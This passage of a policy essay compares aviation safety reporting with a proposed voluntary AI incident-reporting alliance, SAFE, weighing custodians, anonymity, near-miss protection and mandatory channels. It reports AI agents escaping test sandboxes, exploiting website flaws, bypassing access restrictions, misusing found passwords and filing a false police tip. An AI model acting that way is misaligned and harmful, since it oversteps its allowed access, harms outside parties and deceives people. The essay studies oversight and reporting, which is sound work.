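| Enforcement | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary to join, then compulsory for listed events |
| Anonymity | Confidential, then de-identified | Confidential on request | Confidential report, but public facts where appropriate |
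| Action afterwards | Alerts, studies, a newsletter and a public database | Analysis, and possible referral to other agencies | Notices to those affected, recommendations and reusable tests |
| Legal protection | Limits on the report's use, and a penalty waiver | Protection for employees against retaliation | None |

According to Wei and Heim, learning and accountability tend to require opposite designs, because people won't report their own mistakes to an agency that may fine them. They found few systems that pursued both goals. SAFE is meant for learning, but a company that joined would also have to publish its failures, and regulators and victims could still act on them. Those terms are closer to accountability than anything ASRS requires of pilots.

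The main criticism of SAFE's custodian comes from Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official who once reported himself to ASRS for clipping restricted airspace. In *Safe for Whom?*, published by CircleID, he argues that pilots trust ASRS because NASA, which runs it, is a public body that neither regulates them nor competes with their employers, and that SAFE has no equivalent. SAFE's draft admits governments only as "non-controlling observers" and gives no role to any international public institution.

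The Linux Foundation anticipates part of this concern by recommending independent governance, so that no vendor or branch of the industry controls the findings. Airlines trust MITRE, a private non-profit, with their data in ASIAS, which suggests that the holder need not be a government body. But MITRE does not sell aircraft, while several of SAFE's drafters do sell security products. A developer might hesitate to describe its weaknesses to a group that includes its suppliers and rivals.

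Accascina also wants a firm rule of "reports confidential, lessons public". ASRS makes its newsletter and database public, whereas SAFE would publish some findings, subject to safety considerations. Accascina fears that companies will treat embarrassment as a safety consideration. Any exception should therefore be narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time, and the company concerned should not be its only judge. This seems right, because many AI developers and users will never join the alliance and can repeat mistakes its members already understand.

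The draft says that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", according to the newsletter of the software vendor TinyFish. A victim who sues could therefore demand the logs that the company kept for SAFE. Instead of legal protection, the alliance is relying on security teams' habit of sharing information about threats. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", but he was talking about companies interested in the scheme. Security teams also mostly share what they know about attackers, whereas SAFE would ask them to describe harm that their own companies' products did to other people.

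### A pilot's waiver and a company's immunity

Justin Philip Flores, a reader who commented on the CircleID article, thought that after weeks of disclosures about escaped models, it would be hard to win support for a law giving AI companies the protection that SAFE lacks. Accascina called this a very good point and replied only that SAFE would at least provide a common record where none exists.

The American waiver strengthens Flores's objection, because it spares only the individual pilot a penalty and does not stop an injured passenger from suing. The EU and Californian duties to report AI incidents fall on companies, which can face lawsuits from victims as well as fines. Immunity from those lawsuits would give AI companies much more protection than the waiver gives pilots, because it would take away victims' right to compensation.

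Flores also pointed out that controllers can see an aircraft on radar whether or not its pilot reports anything. This is part of why the waiver is valuable, since a pilot who may already have been seen has a good reason to file. A developer that expects nobody to notice an incident has much less to gain from a similar waiver. The difference is smaller when an agent attacks an outside system, because the victim may notice, as Hugging Face did in July. But if an agent misbehaves only inside its developer's own network, outsiders have no comparable way to detect it.

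Wei and Heim add other reasons to doubt that aviation's voluntary programmes would suit AI. Developers compete on the technical details that a useful report would contain. Unions help run airlines' internal programmes, but the AI industry has virtually no unions. A close partnership between the regulator and a few powerful companies could also lead the regulator to serve the companies' interests.

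Aviation's nearest precedent for protecting companies is to keep their information secret. The FAA's October 2026 order keeps what companies voluntarily share with the US Aviation Safety Team from the public, but it does not excuse violations. AI companies might accept a similar arrangement. Lawmakers would find it easier to defend than immunity, though it would do little to reassure a company that mainly fears lawsuits.

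### Hiding one developer among four

NASA can usually keep a pilot anonymous because there are many thousands of others, but there are so few frontier developers that the details of a report could reveal its source, as they can at a small airport. In July, a bulletin about an agent that escaped from a hacking test and stole the answers from a website would have pointed to OpenAI even without naming it.

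Suppose four developers contribute to a pool, and its holder warns that agents at two of them have used passwords they came across by accident. An outsider has six possible pairs to choose from, but each of the two developers that reported knows that the other is one of only three companies. One further detail, such as that anyone can download the model, might identify the other developer.

Removing more detail would better protect developers, but engineers need to know the model's version, tools and permissions to learn from the failure. The holder could avoid some of this conflict by publishing a test for the faulty safeguard instead of an account of the incident. An instruction such as "Check whether agents in a closed test can still download software packages" is useful to every developer and reveals little about who found the problem. SAFE's plan to publish reusable tests and detection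 rules suits a small industry better than publishing narratives, as the ASRS database does.

Serious incidents are harder to hide, and developers may have less reason to try. Under SAFE, the victim would learn the developer's identity at once, and the public would often learn it within 30 days. De-identification is most useful for near misses, where no victim needs to be told and a developer can easily leave the event unreported.

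### Incidents that nobody has noticed

A pilot often knows within minutes that something went wrong, but an AI developer has to find an incident before it can report one, because it may run millions of agent sessions that no person ever reads.

In October 2026 Anthropic described previously undisclosed cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude exploited basic software flaws to run commands, submitted forms it should not have, and bypassed restrictions on some public data. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. In one case Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide and claimed to remember seeing somebody who matched the description.

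Anthropic considered these cases less severe than its earlier ones. It informed the agencies and the White House, and withheld the names of the affected organisations because some had asked it to. According to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026), the actions took place during both tests and internal use, and Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

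The headline of Moon (2026), *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, fits the exploited software flaws better than the police tip. Claude apparently used the police form as any visitor could, and the problem was that the tip was false. SAFE's three categories concern unauthorised access and confidential data, so they would probably not cover the tip, although a false lead in a murder inquiry could do real harm. Wei and Heim separate safety, security and rights incidents because a system built for one type can easily miss the others.

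The scale of the search is the bigger difficulty. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests, and found four. That is about one in 120 million. Flores claims that Anthropic had not been looking at its own logs until OpenAI's disclosure. If so, a reporting duty would have produced no reports before then, even if Anthropic had fully complied.

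The number of reports therefore depends heavily on how hard each developer looks for incidents. Suppose two developers each have 40 incidents in a year, spread evenly through their records. One checks every transcript and reports all 40, while the other checks a tenth and reports about four. The second appears ten times as safe. Anyone comparing developers in a pool would first need to know how many sessions each had searched and by what method.

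The EU code's deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, which also gives it no reason to look for incidents. The FAA's rule for pilots is stricter, because the ten days for claiming the waiver start when the pilot knew or should have known of the violation. A similar rule for developers would require somebody to define a reasonable search. That would be difficult, but no harder than much of what the laws already require of developers.

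Outsiders can fill some of the gaps. Flores cites the case of ROME, an Alibaba agent whose escape was detected by a cloud firewall. The team first took it for an ordinary security breach, and traced it to their own agent only by comparing the firewall's timestamps with the training records. Wei and Heim cite the FAA's database of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, where air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that others had also reported. An AI pool that accepted reports from website owners and cloud companies would include some failures that developers had missed.

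### A public holder

The first way to improve on SAFE would be to give the reports to a public body that does not regulate AI, such as NIST. Wei and Heim found that such bodies tend to earn more trust because they cannot punish anyone. They also have less reason than a regulator to discourage reports that make the regulator look bad. A body with a legal mandate could publish lessons that its contributors would rather keep private.

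The argument against independence is that independent systems have often attracted few reports. The NASA-run system for veterans' hospitals received about 125 a year. Wei and Heim also cite the railway system, C3RS, which only 23 of about 800 American railway companies had joined, and conclude that the ASRS model has not succeeded elsewhere. That conclusion is too harsh, since derailments fell at three of C3RS's four pilot sites, but most railways did not join. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so if two did not take part, the pooled data would have a large gap.

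A public body holding incident reports would also need legal limits on what it could pass to prosecutors and regulators. The 2024 plan for NIST did not specify any. Without such limits, developers would be reporting to the government as a whole, much as pilots under the 1975 programme were reporting to the FAA.

### Protection for employees

Protecting people who work at AI companies is the closest of the four options to what ASRS does. An engineer who sees an agent get round a restriction may not want to hide it, even if the company does. Croxton and colleagues wanted the law to forbid employers from blocking or punishing such reports, and pointed to accusations that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from speaking out. This protection does not harm victims, because it does not shield the company from anybody.

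Pilots mainly fear losing their licence, which the FAA can promise not to suspend. A regulator's waiver would not protect AI engineers, because they have no licence and mainly fear losing their job. C3RS is the closer model, because railways agreed not to discipline workers for the events they reported. Even that may not be enough in a team of five, where colleagues can guess who wrote the report.

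Companies will object that staff could reveal trade secrets or dangerous technical details, or mistake a harmless test for an escape. An organization that holds the reports and has cleared experts on staff could handle most of these problems, as NASA's analysts do when they call people who filed reports to clear up misunderstandings. California's SB 53 already protects certain safety staff who warn of catastrophic risks, but an engineer who reports a blocked command would need wider protection.

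### Limited protection for near misses

Lawmakers who would never excuse a company for hacking a hospital might still protect its report of a failed attempt, because nobody was harmed and so nobody would lose a legal claim. According to Wei and Heim, researchers on incident reporting agree that people who report their own near misses should not be punished for it. They also cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if the law kept their reports out of court proceedings. Fear of litigation may also make records less complete, since companies that expect a lawsuit sometimes write less down.

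The best model is probably the FAA's ban on using ASRS reports, without its waiver of penalties. If the retailer's agent tried to delete live customer records and failed because it lacked permission, neither a regulator nor a plaintiff could use the developer's report of the attempt against the developer. They could still use evidence from the retailer or the original logs. The protection would not apply if the agent succeeded in deleting the records. It would also exclude deliberate or reckless conduct, as aviation's protections do.

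The obvious risk is that companies will describe harm as a near miss. OpenAI's July hack injured nobody, but it should not qualify as a near miss because it had a victim. A workable definition would have to exclude any event that reached an outside system or exposed anyone's data, even if the damage was small. Vague definitions have already caused problems in car safety reporting. When American rules left it unclear which documents about safety defects manufacturers had to hand over, some denied that there were any defects, and one later recalled its cars for the faults in question.

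### A mandatory channel beside a voluntary one

Wei and Heim, like Dixon and Frase, favour both mandatory and voluntary reporting channels, as in European aviation. A purely voluntary pool depends on the companies with the most to hide choosing to report, and the three best-known frontier developers had not joined SAFE when it appeared. Mandatory duties like those in the EU and California cover mostly serious harm, so a pool built only on them would leave out the more numerous near misses.

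Some evidence suggests that mandatory reporting changes how companies behave. Wei and Heim cite a study of American laws that require companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. It found that complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1%, possibly because companies took more care. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that stopped exempting breaches of encrypted data when the thieves also took the key. Data breaches are well defined and happen often, so these figures give little indication of how large the effect would be for AI.

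More channels also mean more paperwork. In American cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap. A developer could owe reports on a single AI incident to the EU, several states and SAFE, each with its own form and deadline. A single form like FLARE-AI's would remove much of the burden.

Mandatory and voluntary reports can use the same form but go to different recipients. If the regulator that receives mandatory reports could also read the voluntary ones, developers would treat both as evidence against them and report as little as possible. If the channels were completely separate, a company could submit a serious incident through the confidential one and claim to have reported it. The law would therefore have to state that a voluntary report never satisfies a duty to report, and that the protection for near misses ends if the event turns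 out to have harmed somebody.
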